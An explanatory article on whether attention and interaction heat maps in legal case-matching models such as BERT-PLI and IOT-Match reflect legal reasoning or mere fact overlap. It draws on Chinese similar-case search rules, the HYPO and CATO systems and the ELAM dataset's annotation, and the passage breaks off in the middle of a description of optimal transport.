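# Do attention and interaction matrices in legal case-matching models show legal reasoning or only overlapping facts?

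## How a case-matching model compares two cases

Legal case matching is the task of predicting, from the texts of two court cases, whether they match, partly match or do not match. A related task, legal case retrieval, ranks many candidate cases by their relevance to one query case. Before producing an output, many neural networks for these tasks split both cases into sentences or paragraphs and compute a score for every pair that takes one piece from each case. The grid of these scores is called an interaction matrix. Researchers often present it as a heat map, with darker cells for higher scores, and offer the heat map as an explanation of the model's output.

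In a heat map comparing two cases, a dark cell where two sentences cross might mean that the model has found a legal similarity between the cases, or only that both sentences describe a scuffle outside a bar. Readers will probably assume the first. Telling which is right takes evidence about particular models. It also takes some arithmetic, because people draw at least three different quantities as heat maps, and a dark cell means something different in each.

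### Why courts look for similar cases

In common-law countries such as the United States and Canada, earlier decisions are a source of law, so a lawyer preparing an argument has to find the ones that support it. COLIEE, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment, tests software on this search, mostly using decisions of the Federal Court of Canada. For each query case, the software has to pick out from a set of candidates the "noticed" cases, a legal term for earlier cases that bear on the new one. The 2019 training set had 285 query cases with 200 candidates each (*A Summary of the COLIEE 2019 Competition*). In the 2020 training data, a query case had only about five noticed cases on average (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *THUIR@COLIEE-2020*).

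Chinese courts start from written statutes, and precedents do not generally bind them, but judges must sometimes search for similar past cases. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance in July 2020 that sets out when a search is compulsory, which the Library of Congress's *China* (2020) summarises. A judge must search when there is a proposal to send the case to the specialised judges' meeting or the adjudication committee, when the governing principle is unclear or unsettled, when a court president or division head asks for it, and in "other relevant circumstances". The purpose is to make judgments more consistent. If the search turns up one of the Supreme People's Court's official Guiding Cases, the court should refer to it unless newer law conflicts with it. Judges may consider the other cases they find but need not follow them.

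A newer collection, the People's Court Case Database, has a similar standing. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (2024), judges must include it in a similar-case search and may draw on its "reference cases" in their reasoning, but may not use them as the basis of a judgment. Supreme People's Court Monitor explains elsewhere that reference cases rank below Guiding Cases and above all others.

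The 2020 guidance counts a case as similar if it resembles the pending one in its basic facts, its points of dispute or its questions of applying the law. Two cases can easily agree on one of these and differ on another. A matching model is trained on pairs of cases with labels, usually 0 for a mismatch, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a match. It has to learn to compute the label from the text without being given the guidance's criteria as rules.

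### BERT-PLI and the map of paragraph pairs

The first obstacle was the length of the documents. BERT, the language model that much of this work builds on, can take in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The legal and patent documents in *Cross-domain Retrieval in the Legal and Patent Domains* (Althammer, Hofstätter and Hanbury, 2020) average 11,100 words. *BERT-PLI* (Shao, Mao and colleagues, 2020) worked within this limit by comparing cases paragraph by paragraph (PLI stands for "paragraph-level interactions").

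A word-matching method that takes little compute first narrows the candidates, to the best 30 in the version that Shao and colleagues entered in COLIEE 2020. The program then splits the query case and one candidate into paragraphs. Althammer and colleagues, who describe the procedure clearly but could not reproduce the original results, used paragraphs of 256 tokens, so that two paragraphs roughly fill BERT's window. They kept the original limits of 54 paragraphs from the query case and 40 from the candidate, and the program leaves out any text beyond those limits.

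BERT processes each pair of paragraphs as one text. For each pair, the model keeps a single vector, a list of numbers that BERT computes at a special marker at the start of the text. Two full-length cases need 54 × 40 = 2,160 passes. The vector carries information about relevance because the researchers had already trained BERT on a smaller legal task, predicting whether a paragraph from an earlier case entails a fragment of a new decision.

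Each cell of the BERT-PLI map holds a vector, while the interaction matrices behind most heat maps hold one score per cell. Drawing the map requires reducing each vector to a single number, and the picture will depend on the reduction method.

The next step is max-pooling. For each paragraph of the query case, the model keeps the largest value at each vector position across the row of candidate paragraphs. Suppose there are only two candidate paragraphs, with vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7). Max-pooling gives (0.9, 0.7), which matches neither paragraph's vector. Shao and colleagues use this step to capture the strongest matching signals for each query paragraph. It does capture them, but the later layers receive no record of which candidate paragraph supplied each value.

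A recurrent network then processes the pooled vectors of the query paragraphs in order, carrying information forward from each one to the next. An attention layer weights the network's outputs and sums them into one vector for the pair of cases. A final layer uses this vector to predict whether the candidate case is relevant to the query case.

### Sentence vectors and raw scores

Two later case-matching models work with sentences and encode each one separately. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction*, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance*, both take their sentence vectors from a BERT model pretrained on Chinese legal cases. Separate encoding saves a great deal of computation because a search system can encode its stored cases in advance. Xu and colleagues' model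 took about 77 milliseconds to re-rank 100 candidates on one graphics processor. However, BERT never processes the two sentences together, so the model has to compare them afterwards using only their vectors.

In the model of Xu and colleagues the basic score for a pair of sentences is a distance with a minus sign in front:

$$c_{ij} = -\lVert f(\mathbf{x}_i) - f(\mathbf{y}_j) \rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the vector of sentence $i$ in the first case, $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the vector of sentence $j$ in the second, and $f$ is a small neural network that transforms both vectors before the model measures the straight-line distance between them. The highest possible score is 0, when the transformed vectors are identical, and the score falls as the distance grows. Yu and colleagues compute a similar semantic matrix without the minus sign, so a high number means that two sentences are unlike, and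 a heat map of their matrix needs its colours reversed.

Training adjusts the network $f$ to predict the final labels correctly, so the distance is not a fixed measure of shared wording. Training could reduce the distance between two sentences that make the same legal point in different words. It could equally make the model more sensitive to wording and events, if those are enough to predict most of the labels. The formula allows both, so only experiments can show which happened.

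The grid can also leave out much of a case. Xu and colleagues cap each case at 15 sentences of at most 150 tokens, so the grid has no more than 225 cells. That suits one of their datasets, where cases average about 16 sentences. In another, cases average 98 sentences, so most of a typical case has no row or column.

### From scores to attention weights

The raw scores do not go straight into the rest of the model. For each sentence of the first case, the model of Xu and colleagues converts the row of scores into attention weights, using the softmax function:

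$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(c_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(c_{ik})}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights in the row sum to one. The model then multiplies each sentence vector of the second case by its weight, adds up the products, and attaches the sum to the vector of sentence $i$. Each sentence of the first case is therefore paired with a weighted average of the second case's sentence vectors.

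Suppose the second case has three sentences, and sentence A of the first case scores −1, −2 and −4 against them. The exponentials of these scores are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which sum to about 0.52. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding.

Sentence B is about something that never comes up in the second case, and it scores −11, −12 and −14. Its weights are also 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Every score is ten lower, so every exponential is smaller by the same factor of about 22,000, which cancels in the division.

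The model also normalises in the other direction, down the columns, to give each sentence of the second case its own mixture from the first. If A and B are the only sentences in the first case, the full set of numbers looks like this:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw score | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| B, raw score | −11 | −12 | −14 |
| A, weight along the row | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
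| B, weight along the row | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| A, weight down the column | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, weight down the column | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

A and B look identical in a heat map of the row weights. B has no counterpart in the other case, but its row still has a darkest cell because the weights must sum to one and some sentence must get the largest share, unless they all tie. The weight of 0.71 shows that sentence 1 is closer to B than sentences 2 and 3 are, but it doesn't show that all three are far from B.

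With the column weights, B fades out, as it should. But the three cells of A are equally dark, so the picture no longer shows that A is much closer to sentence 1 than to sentence 3.

The overall scale of the distances also affects the weights. Halving A's scores to −0.5, −1 and −2 changes the row weights to 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, which keeps the order but makes the contrast much weaker. Training sets the scale through $f$, so a heat map with a few black cells and many white ones may partly reflect how widely training happened to spread the vectors.

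The network keeps B's own vector attached to its mixture, so later layers can in principle detect a mismatch between the two that a person looking at the row weights cannot see.

### Three quantities that look the same on paper

Of the three quantities, only the raw cross-case scores are comparable across the whole grid. A cell with −1 marks a closer pair than a cell with −11, wherever the cells are. But no particular distance counts as a match, because the units have no meaning outside the trained model.

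Cross-case attention weights can be compared only along the direction in which the model normalised them. Weights normalised by row can show which sentence of the second case comes closest to a given sentence of the first. If the darkest cell in one row is darker than the darkest cell in another, it does not necessarily mark a better match, because the other sentences in its row may have scored lower.

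Attention over the sentences of a single case gives each sentence a weight, and the weights sum to one. Each weight determines how much its sentence contributes to a vector that summarises the case. BERT-PLI has a layer of this kind over the paragraphs of the query case, and Xu and colleagues use another to favour sentences that relate to the law articles their model predicts. When plotted, the weights form a single strip in which dark sentences contribute heavily to the summary, but the strip does not link them to particular sentences in the other case.

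Published figures can obscure these distinctions. Xu and colleagues show three heat maps for one pair of cases and describe all three as attention scores in the caption. But for two of the maps, the caption cites the definitions of the raw matrices, before any softmax, and the third map combines a cross-case matrix with the single-case attention. To compare cells in different rows, a reader would need to know which numbers were plotted, and the caption doesn't make that clear.

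### From the grid to the label

The model still does a good deal of computation after the sentences have their mixtures. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a recurrent network processes the sentences of each case in both directions, so that each sentence's representation depends on its neighbours. Max-pooling then keeps the largest value at each position across all the sentences, reducing the case to one vector of 1,536 numbers. Its values can come from different sentences. A parallel branch, which uses the text of law articles, adds further vectors.

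The final classifier takes these case vectors and the absolute difference between them as input, but not the grid itself. A linear layer produces one number for each label, and a second softmax, over the labels, turns those numbers into probabilities of a mismatch, a partial match and a match. For retrieval, the model instead computes the cosine similarity of the two case vectors and ranks the candidates by it.

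The recurrent network and the classifier have their own trained parameters, so two models could produce the same interaction matrix and heat map for a pair of cases but predict different labels.

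## Fact overlap, legal elements and disputes

Sentences from two court cases can resemble each other in several ways, and a high score in an interaction matrix could come from any of them. There are four grades of similarity to keep apart:

- Shared wording: both sentences contain "rented house" and "safe".
- Similar events: in both cases the police search a home and find something illegal, however the sentences put it.
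- The same legal element: the facts of both cases satisfy the same condition that the law sets for an offence or a claim, such as possessing an illegal drug.
- The same contested point: the parties in both cases disagreed about the same thing, such as whether the defendant knew the drugs were there, and the courts settled it for comparable reasons.

Fact overlap means similarity in wording or events, regardless of legal importance. A shared legal element or contested point is a legal similarity. The grades for factual and legal similarity often agree, because people who commit the same offence tend to do similar things and judges tend to describe them in similar words. A model could therefore get many labels right from fact overlap alone, so the informative cases are those where the grades differ.

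### What the Supreme People's Court asks for

The wording of the court's 2020 guidance leaves it unclear whether a similar case has to match on all three criteria: basic facts, points of dispute and questions of applying the law. The Library of Congress joins them with "or". The Chinese sentence, which appears in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), lists the three without "and" or "or" and ends with a word meaning "etc." The legal scholar Lu Xu also reads the list as "or" in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (2025) and calls the resulting idea of a similar case "remarkably broad". Xu and colleagues, whose matching model uses law articles, read the guidance as requiring an assessment of all three. The rule is stricter for Guiding Cases, which a court has to follow only if both the basic facts and the application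 of law are similar.

The term "basic facts" also needs interpreting. *How Chinese Judges Search for Similar Cases* (China Justice Observer, 2020) summarises a test proposed in 2013 by Yu Tongzhi, a judge of the Supreme People's Court. Under his test, the pending case must match the Guiding Case on all "necessary facts", which are those a judge must rely on to reach a conclusion about the key points or disputed issues. Other facts may differ, as long as the differences are not enough to overturn the legal assessment.

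Under this test, even comparing facts depends on law, because a judge cannot pick out the necessary facts without knowing which points decide the case. Yu also lets judges widen or narrow the set of necessary facts when nothing fits exactly. According to China Justice Observer, a system meant partly to limit judges' discretion therefore relies on that discretion to find similar cases. Two experts could reasonably label the same pair of cases differently.

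### Drugs in a safe, guns in a safe

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three Chinese criminal cases. In the query case, police seized 14 packs of methamphetamine and one of ketamine from a safe in the defendant's rented house. In one candidate case, police found two guns and some ammunition in a safe in another defendant's rented house. In the other, they found a bag of white crystal that tested positive for methamphetamine in the front compartment of an electric bicycle.

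The gun case has nearly the same story as the query, with a rented house, a search and a safe containing something illegal. But it falls under Article 128 of the Criminal Law, on illegally holding guns and ammunition, while the query falls under Article 348, on illegally holding drugs. The experts labelled the pair a mismatch. They labelled the bicycle case a match for the query because Article 348 also applies to it, although it involves no house or safe.

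A program that gives extra weight to rare words might rank the candidates correctly with no information about either article, because "methamphetamine" occurs in both drug cases and not in the gun case. A dark cell where the two methamphetamine sentences cross would be weak evidence of legal reasoning, because wording, events and legal element all agree there. A dark cell where the two sentences about safes cross would be stronger evidence of fact overlap.

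The safe can also matter legally. Suppose the defendant in the query case admitted that the packs contained drugs but denied knowing they were in the safe, pointing out that a flatmate also had the key. The court would have to decide how far access to a locked container proves knowledge of its contents. An earlier gun case that settled this question might then help more than the bicycle case, despite the different article. Whether a fact matters legally can depend on what the parties dispute, so nobody can check a heat map against a fixed list of relevant words.

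Amounts also matter. Article 348 sets a minimum sentence of seven years for possessing 50 grams or more of methamphetamine. Two case descriptions could be identical except that one defendant had 51 grams and the other 49, and the minimum would apply only to the first.

### A stolen credit card

In another hard example, the defendant stole a credit card and used it, and the two candidate cases are a credit card fraud and a theft. Under Chinese law the theft case is more relevant, because Article 196 of the Criminal Law directs courts to punish as theft the stealing and use of a credit card. The fraud case looks more similar, since both defendants spent money with somebody else's card and both judgments will mention cards, banks and withdrawals, while the theft case might involve a bicycle or a wallet.

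The offence depends on how the defendant got the card. Someone who finds a lost card and uses it commits credit card fraud, so changing "stole" to "found" can change the offence even if the other facts stay the same.

The credit card case is a better test than the safe case because a reader who understood every event in it would still probably choose the wrong candidate without knowing the rule, whereas ordinary knowledge is enough to tell guns from drugs. A model could learn the rule's effect from labelled examples without having the text of Article 196, but it would need enough examples in which stolen cards and found cards led to different labels.

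### How HYPO argues from cases

Researchers in AI and law were working on this problem long before anyone applied neural networks to it. In a well-known line of decisions, courts had treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. The objects have little in common by everyday standards, but each was dangerous in a way that people could not see.

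*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a 1980s program that represents such legal similarities explicitly. HYPO works on American trade secret law, where a plaintiff complains that a defendant has misappropriated confidential business information. It compares cases along "dimensions", each of which links a group of facts to a legal conclusion and specifies which changes in those facts help which party. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret. The plaintiff's claim gets weaker as that number rises.

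Their worked example comes from a dispute over a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers. The plaintiff, Crown Industries, had sold the packs to a few customers and disclosed information about them. HYPO generates an argument in three steps:

1. For the defendant, it cites *Midland-Ross*, in which a plaintiff who had disclosed its secrets to outsiders lost.
2. For Crown, it answers that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, while Crown had told only a handful. It adds *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won after telling 6,000.
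3. For the defendant again, it replies that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, and Crown's had not.

HYPO can then change a fact to test its effect. If Crown's outsiders had also promised secrecy, *Data General* would become the closest precedent and Crown would have the stronger argument. HYPO's analysis does not use the door openers. In the real case, the court relied on *Midland-Ross*, the precedent that HYPO had picked for the defendant.

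### Factors and distinctions in CATO

HYPO's successor, CATO, replaced most of the sliding scales with factors, which are either present or absent. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that gives a reason to decide for one side. CATO has 26, 13 for each party. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, works through three simplified cases with names that describe them:

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
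|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Plaintiff | Plaintiff took security measures; defendant used deception | Plaintiff told outsiders; information was available elsewhere |
| *NoMeasures* | Defendant | Defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff told outsiders; information was available elsewhere |
| *Bribed* | Undecided | Defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff told outsiders; others could reverse-engineer the information |

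*Bribed* shares two factors with *Deceived* and two with *NoMeasures*. Those precedents had opposite outcomes, so counting shared factors doesn't settle the new case, even though every factor in the table matters legally.

A lawyer who wants a court not to follow a precedent has to distinguish it by pointing to a difference that makes the precedent a poor guide. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which turns this skill into tasks for language models, counts a difference as a distinction only if the precedent has a factor that helped its winner and the new case lacks it, or the new case has a factor that would have helped the precedent's loser and the precedent lacks it. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) explains that the rule has to specify which side a difference favours because a difference may strengthen the new case.

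Four factors appear in only one of *Bribed* and *Deceived*. The defendant can use two of them to distinguish the cases. The deception that helped the plaintiff win *Deceived* is missing from *Bribed*, and the plaintiff's case in *Bribed* is weaker because others could reverse-engineer the information. The other two differences help the plaintiff. *Bribed* involves bribery, and it lacks a weakness of the plaintiff's case in *Deceived*, where the information was available elsewhere.

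A reader cannot tell from an interaction matrix of the kind described earlier which party a difference favours, even if later layers can extract this from the vectors. The matrix records only the distance between each pair of sentence vectors, and that distance is the same whichever sentence comes first.

The plaintiff can also play down a distinction, for example by arguing that bribery can substitute for deception because both are improper ways to get information. The plaintiff could instead argue that a factor on its side cancels an extra factor on the defendant's side, but Bench-Capon finds such arguments unconvincing when the two factors concern unrelated matters. Identifying what the parties dispute first leaves fewer possible replies. A successful claim requires both a valuable secret that its owner protected and misappropriation of that secret. If nobody disputes that the defendant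 used improper means, the difference between bribery and deception no longer matters. *NoMeasures* is also a poor precedent on whether the plaintiff protected its secret, since the plaintiff in that case took no security measures.

The remaining question is whether information can be a trade secret if others could work it out from the product. Bench-Capon cites *Mason*, a real case about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The court held that easy duplication did not by itself stop the recipe from being a trade secret, and weighed it against the other evidence. *Mason* involved a breach of confidence and no bribery, so its story differs from that of *Bribed*, but it resolves this question. That gives the match the highest of the four grades, which requires hardly any fact overlap between the two cases.

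Factors fit Chinese cases less well. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (2024) points out that factors are of limited use where lawyers cite cases to support a reading of a statute, as in civil-law systems. A factor is a reason that other reasons can outweigh, whereas an element of a criminal offense is a condition that must hold. If a white powder turns out to be flour, even overwhelming proof that the defendant possessed it cannot establish drug possession. The two approaches can work together, with the statute supplying the conditions and comparison with earlier cases helping to decide whether a disputed condition holds. Some later trade secret programs have this structure, with strict rules at the top and factors underneath.

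### Facts are where the comparison starts

Attention to facts is part of legal reasoning, and both HYPO and most lawyers begin with facts. In *指导性案例中的案件事实陈述及其编撰*, an article on how Guiding Cases state their facts, Yang Zhiwen calls the stated facts the logical starting point for judging whether two cases are alike. *类案适用的司法论证* ("Judicial Argumentation on Application of Similar Cases") also takes the stated facts as the standard of similarity, but has the judge then answer objections that a difference is important or that an important similarity is missing. Tu and Zhang (2022), in *论执纪执法指导性案例的参照适用问题*, describe the method for Guiding Cases as starting from the point of dispute instead. None of these accounts treats counting common facts as enough to judge whether two cases are alike.

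Lu Xu examined more than 10,000 Chinese judgments, mostly from 2019 to 2021, and found that courts apply Guiding Cases very narrowly. The most cited is Guiding Case 24, about a pedestrian whose osteoporosis worsened an injury in a traffic accident. The court did not reduce the compensation on account of her condition. Later courts have typically declined to apply the case outside traffic accidents, for example when a child playing with a twig injured someone's eye, so it has not become a general rule that wrongdoers must take their victims as they find them. Some courts have also distinguished osteoporosis, as a natural effect of ageing, from diseases such as heart conditions.

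Several courts gave a legal reason for requiring a traffic accident. The Guiding Case concerned compulsory traffic insurance, and the policy behind that insurance does not extend to cases involving twigs. The type of event therefore has legal weight here, although requiring it to match may look superficial to an outsider. In other judgments, the court offered only one sentence, stating that the Guiding Case had different facts. A model trained on such decisions could learn to match types of accident without learning when the type matters, and its predictions would often agree with the courts.

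Sometimes a search only needs to match facts. Lu Xu describes a judge who used a similar-case search to find the usual daily compensation in the area for the loss of a lorry. A model that matched cases because they mention lorries would be suitable for that task.

A better question is whether a model responds to facts according to their legal importance or regardless of it, because a contrast between law and facts is too sharp.

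### Behaviour that would tell them apart

In case matching, legal reasoning can mean judging whether cases are alike by the facts that bear on a legal element or a contested point, and by the legal effect of those facts. A model can meet this definition without generating arguments as HYPO does, but it must respond correctly when the facts change.

When the query about drugs in a safe is matched with the case about the electric bicycle, moving the drugs to a wardrobe should not change the prediction, as long as nobody disputes who controlled them. Neither should rewording the whole description. Replacing the drugs with guns should turn the match into a mismatch, even if nothing else changes. In the credit card example, changing "stole" to "found" should make the fraud case the better match. If the defendant denies knowing what was in the safe, facts about who had the key should start to affect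 the prediction.

A model has to pass both sorts of test, because one that never changes its prediction will pass all the tests with irrelevant edits, and one that changes its prediction after every edit will pass many of the others. The interaction matrix needs checking alongside the prediction, because its cells can change while the label stays the same.

Ordinary test cases are a poor substitute for such edits because the legal facts and the words that express them usually change together. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) encountered this problem with three open language models. They generated thousands of short passages about trade secret disputes and trained simple classifiers to detect each of CATO's 26 factors from the numbers inside the models. The classifiers scored at least 0.998 out of 1 at ranking passages with a factor above passages without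 it. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words, with no language model, also scored close to 1.

In the smallest of the three models, the same single internal feature was best at detecting both that others *could* reverse-engineer the information and that the defendant *had* done so. CATO treats these as separate factors, though passages about them naturally share much of their vocabulary. Zhang and Ashley propose new passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording close, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. Such a passage would still mention the passwords and locked doors, but these would no longer show that the plaintiff had protected its secret.

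## Human alignment labels and a model trained on them

Writing test cases that differ in a single legal fact takes a lot of expert time. Researchers have more often checked interaction matrices by having legal experts mark which sentences of two real cases correspond, then measuring how closely a model's matrix agrees with the marks. The rule the experts followed determines what this agreement can prove.

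In 2022, Yu and colleagues built ELAM (Explainable Legal cAse Matching), the first case-matching dataset with such marks, and IOT-Match, a model that learns from the marks directly.

### How ELAM was made

Yu and colleagues started with 8,955 criminal cases from Faxin, a Chinese legal database. All of them concern obstructing the administration of social order, a broad family of offences that includes forging identity cards and organising people to sell their blood. Each case came with tags such as the law applied, the court and the year. The researchers drew 1,250 query cases at random, chose candidates for each by counting shared tags, and dropped queries with fewer than ten candidates. They set aside 500 of the resulting 5,000 pairs for validation and another 500 for testing. They removed the tags from the final texts.

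This way of choosing candidates limits what the dataset can test. The cases in a pair already share tags, and all the cases come from the same family of offences. The dataset is therefore unlikely to include a pair like the scaffold and the coffee urn, which are legally similar but differ in almost every other way.

A legal expert then worked through each pair in a fixed order:

1. Label every sentence as a key circumstance (an important fact of what happened), a constitutive element (a condition the law requires for the offence), a focus of disputes (a point the parties contest and the court resolves) or none of these. Sentences in the first three classes are called rationale sentences.
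2. Mark which rationale sentences correspond to one in the other case. These marks are the alignment labels.
3. Label the pair as a mismatch, a partial match or a match.
4. Explain the matching label in free text.

An average ELAM case has 16.3 sentences, including 4.8 key circumstances, 6.0 constitutive elements and 1.3 focuses of disputes. About three quarters of all sentences are rationale sentences, so the class is broad. The alignments are more selective, since only about 26% of a case's rationale sentences have a counterpart in the other case.

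### Labels from shared tags, and a stricter alternative

Yu and colleagues built a second dataset, eCAIL, without asking experts to compare cases. It uses private lending disputes from a 2021 competition, in which some sentences already had tags. A program treats every tagged sentence as a rationale sentence and aligns two sentences if their tags are identical. Two cases match if they share more than ten tags, partially match if they share one to ten, and don't match if they share none. The "explanation" is also just the tags joined together. A model that predicts these labels well has learned to estimate how many tags two cases share. The tags have legal content, but the match labels depend only on how many are shared, so eleven incidental tags count for more than the one that decided the case.

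Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) also worked on private lending in *MUSER*, but had civil-law students score each pair of cases on three scales. A pair can earn up to 3 points for facts, up to 3 for the focus of disputes, and 2 for statutory articles if both cases cite the same article and it affected the judgment. A candidate counts as relevant if it scores at least 7 of the 8 points.

Two cases with the same facts and the same key dispute score only 6 points, which is below that threshold. So do two cases with the same facts, a minor shared dispute and a shared article. A relevant candidate must therefore share a key dispute, an influential article and the key facts, though incidental facts such as the calculation of interest may differ. In one of their examples, two cases both involve a repayment agreement, but only one dispute is about limits on interest rates, so the pair does not count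 as strongly relevant despite the similar facts.

Word matching did well even by this standard. On average, 72% of the top five candidates were relevant with TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight, compared with 77% for a method that compared the annotators' legal labels. Li and colleagues had used text similarity to choose the candidates, so the gap might be different in an unfiltered collection. MUSER doesn't record which sentences correspond across cases, so it can't serve directly as a reference for an interaction matrix.

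### What an alignment label means

ELAM does record this. Yu and colleagues define the label for sentence $m$ of the first case and sentence $n$ of the second as

$$\hat{a}_{mn} = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad r_{x_m} = r_{y_n} \ \text{and} \ x_m \cong y_n$$

where $r$ is the rationale type and $\cong$ means "semantically similar". Sentences of different types get 0. The printed definition omits sentences of the same type with different meanings, but these presumably get 0 as well.

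The second condition makes similarity of meaning part of the human labels, so a model that measures only that similarity will agree with many of them, whether or not it responds to anything legal. Li, Ai and colleagues warn in *DELTA* that similar text does not always make one case relevant to another, and ELAM's definition of alignment has no separate test for relevance. Agreement with ELAM's alignments therefore cannot by itself distinguish legal reasoning from fact overlap.

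Requiring aligned sentences to share a type adds some legal content but also excludes some legal links. For example, one judgment may describe an act in its account of the facts, while the other discusses the same kind of act only when explaining why it amounts to an offence. The sentence in the first judgment is a key circumstance and the one in the second is a constitutive element, so they cannot align.

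The experts may have used more legal reasoning in labeling than the formula requires. A lawyer could call two sentences similar because both establish possession, even if one is about drugs in a safe and the other about drugs on a bicycle. Yu and colleagues give no rule for such pairs, but they publish one annotated example.

In the first case, a defendant named Ruan planned with others to cross the border illegally, found help through Facebook, and took part in forging an identity card. In the second, a defendant named Zhou gave photos and personal details to a seller of false documents and used the forged card to find a job. The expert called the pair a partial match and aligned two pairs of sentences:

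- In each case, the court finds that the defendant forged an identity card and that this is the crime of forging identity documents.
- In each case, the court notes that the defendant confessed truthfully, accepted punishment and may receive a lighter sentence.

The first alignment is legally sound, but the wording, events and legal element all agree, so it can't show which of these a model used, as with the two methamphetamine sentences in the earlier example. The second is odder because the expert classed both sentences as constitutive elements, although a confession affects the punishment and is not an element of forging documents. Nearly the same sentence could appear in the judgment of a drug dealer who pleaded guilty. A model can therefore find half of the alignments in this example by matching a stock phrase.

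The expert's written explanation contains more law than the alignment matrix. In it, the expert notes that Ruan's case also involved a border offence and a dispute about whether there was a joint crime, while Zhou's case had no focus of disputes. The matrix can only leave the cells for these points blank. Matching labels can also contradict fact overlap, which these alignments do not. In the example from Xu and colleagues, experts labelled the drugs in a safe and the guns in a safe as a mismatch.

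### Scoring a nearly empty grid

Ruan's case has 16 sentences and Zhou's has 8, so their matrix has 128 cells, two of which are aligned. A program that marks no cells as aligned is right about the other 126, which gives it an accuracy of 98.4%.

The problem shows up in the program's precision (the share of its marked cells that the expert also marked) and recall (the share of the expert's marked cells that the program found).

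| Cells the program marks | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | Undefined | 0% |
| Both aligned cells and two wrong ones | 98.4% | 50% | 100% |
| One aligned cell | 99.2% | 100% | 50% |

The program in the second row finds everything the expert found, but has the same accuracy as the program that finds nothing. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high. Any claim that a heat map agrees with experts needs these measures, calculated on the aligned cells.

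### How far legal experts agree with each other

The same arithmetic applies to two experts. If a second expert also marked two cells in this grid, and only one of them coincided with the first expert's, the two would still agree on 98.4% of the cells. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each expert placed the same number of marks at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and 0.49 for the two imaginary experts.

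Real annotations show similar gaps between raw and chance-corrected agreement. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), three law students marked legal prohibitions, which were rare in the texts. Their raw agreement was 95%, but a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was only 0.49, even after more than ten rounds of training.

Yu and colleagues don't report how well experts agreed on ELAM's alignments or rationale types. The only agreement figure in their paper, 0.95, is for two annotators who judged whether computer-generated explanations had the same meaning as the experts' explanations. Li, Hu and colleagues give no agreement figure for MUSER either. A 2023 review of 29 publications, cited in *Deciphering disagreement*, found that publications often describe legal annotation in a single statement or not at all. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.76 in the publications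 that reported it.

Agreement can be far lower when experts mark the reasons for a legal outcome. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, gave two human rights lawyers the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article that the applicant alleged was violated, the lawyers predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across 76 case-article pairs, the mean kappa for the highlights was 0.24. The highest was 0.56, and three were below zero.

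Some of this disagreement came from vague instructions. Article 6, on fair trials, has many parts, and the lawyers were not told which part was at issue. Their mean kappa was 0.15 for that article and 0.26 for the others. Agreement also tended to fall as the statement of facts got longer. *From Dissonance to Insights* acknowledges that two lawyers can mark the same passage for different reasons, so even shared highlights do not prove shared reasoning.

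ELAM's task should be easier because its cases are short and its experts marked whole sentences. But experts could still disagree about the type of either sentence or about how similar the two are, and any of these disagreements can change the alignment label. Without a second expert's marks on the same pairs, we can't tell how closely a good model should match the labels.

### How IOT-Match computes its alignments

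IOT-Match starts with the semantic matrix described earlier, the grid of distances between sentence vectors, here written $\mathbf{C}^s$. A second network predicts the rationale type of every sentence. From these predictions the model builds a matrix $\mathbf{C}^r$, with a 1 where both sentences are rationale sentences of the same type and a 0 everywhere else. The two matrices combine into a grid of costs:

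$$\mathbf{C} = \mathbf{C}^s + \epsilon\,\mathbf{C}^r$$

Because $\epsilon$ is negative, a shared type lowers a pair's cost. A low cost thus reflects similar meaning and the same type, the two conditions that define an alignment label.

It is unclear how much weight a shared type has relative to a difference in meaning, because Yu and colleagues do not give a value for $\epsilon$. They list values from 0 to −200 for another setting, $\gamma$, but their method requires $\gamma$ to be positive. Those values may be meant for $\epsilon$, in which case a shared type could outweigh a very large difference in meaning.

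The model then turns the costs into alignments by optimal transport, a method that is easiest to picture as moving earth. Each of the $M$ sentences in the first case has a pile containing $1/M$ of the earth, and each of the $N$ sentences in the second has a hole with room for $1/N$. The aim is to move all the earth into the holes as cheaply as possible. If $a_{mn}$ is the amount that goes from sentence $m$ to sentence $n$, the best plan is

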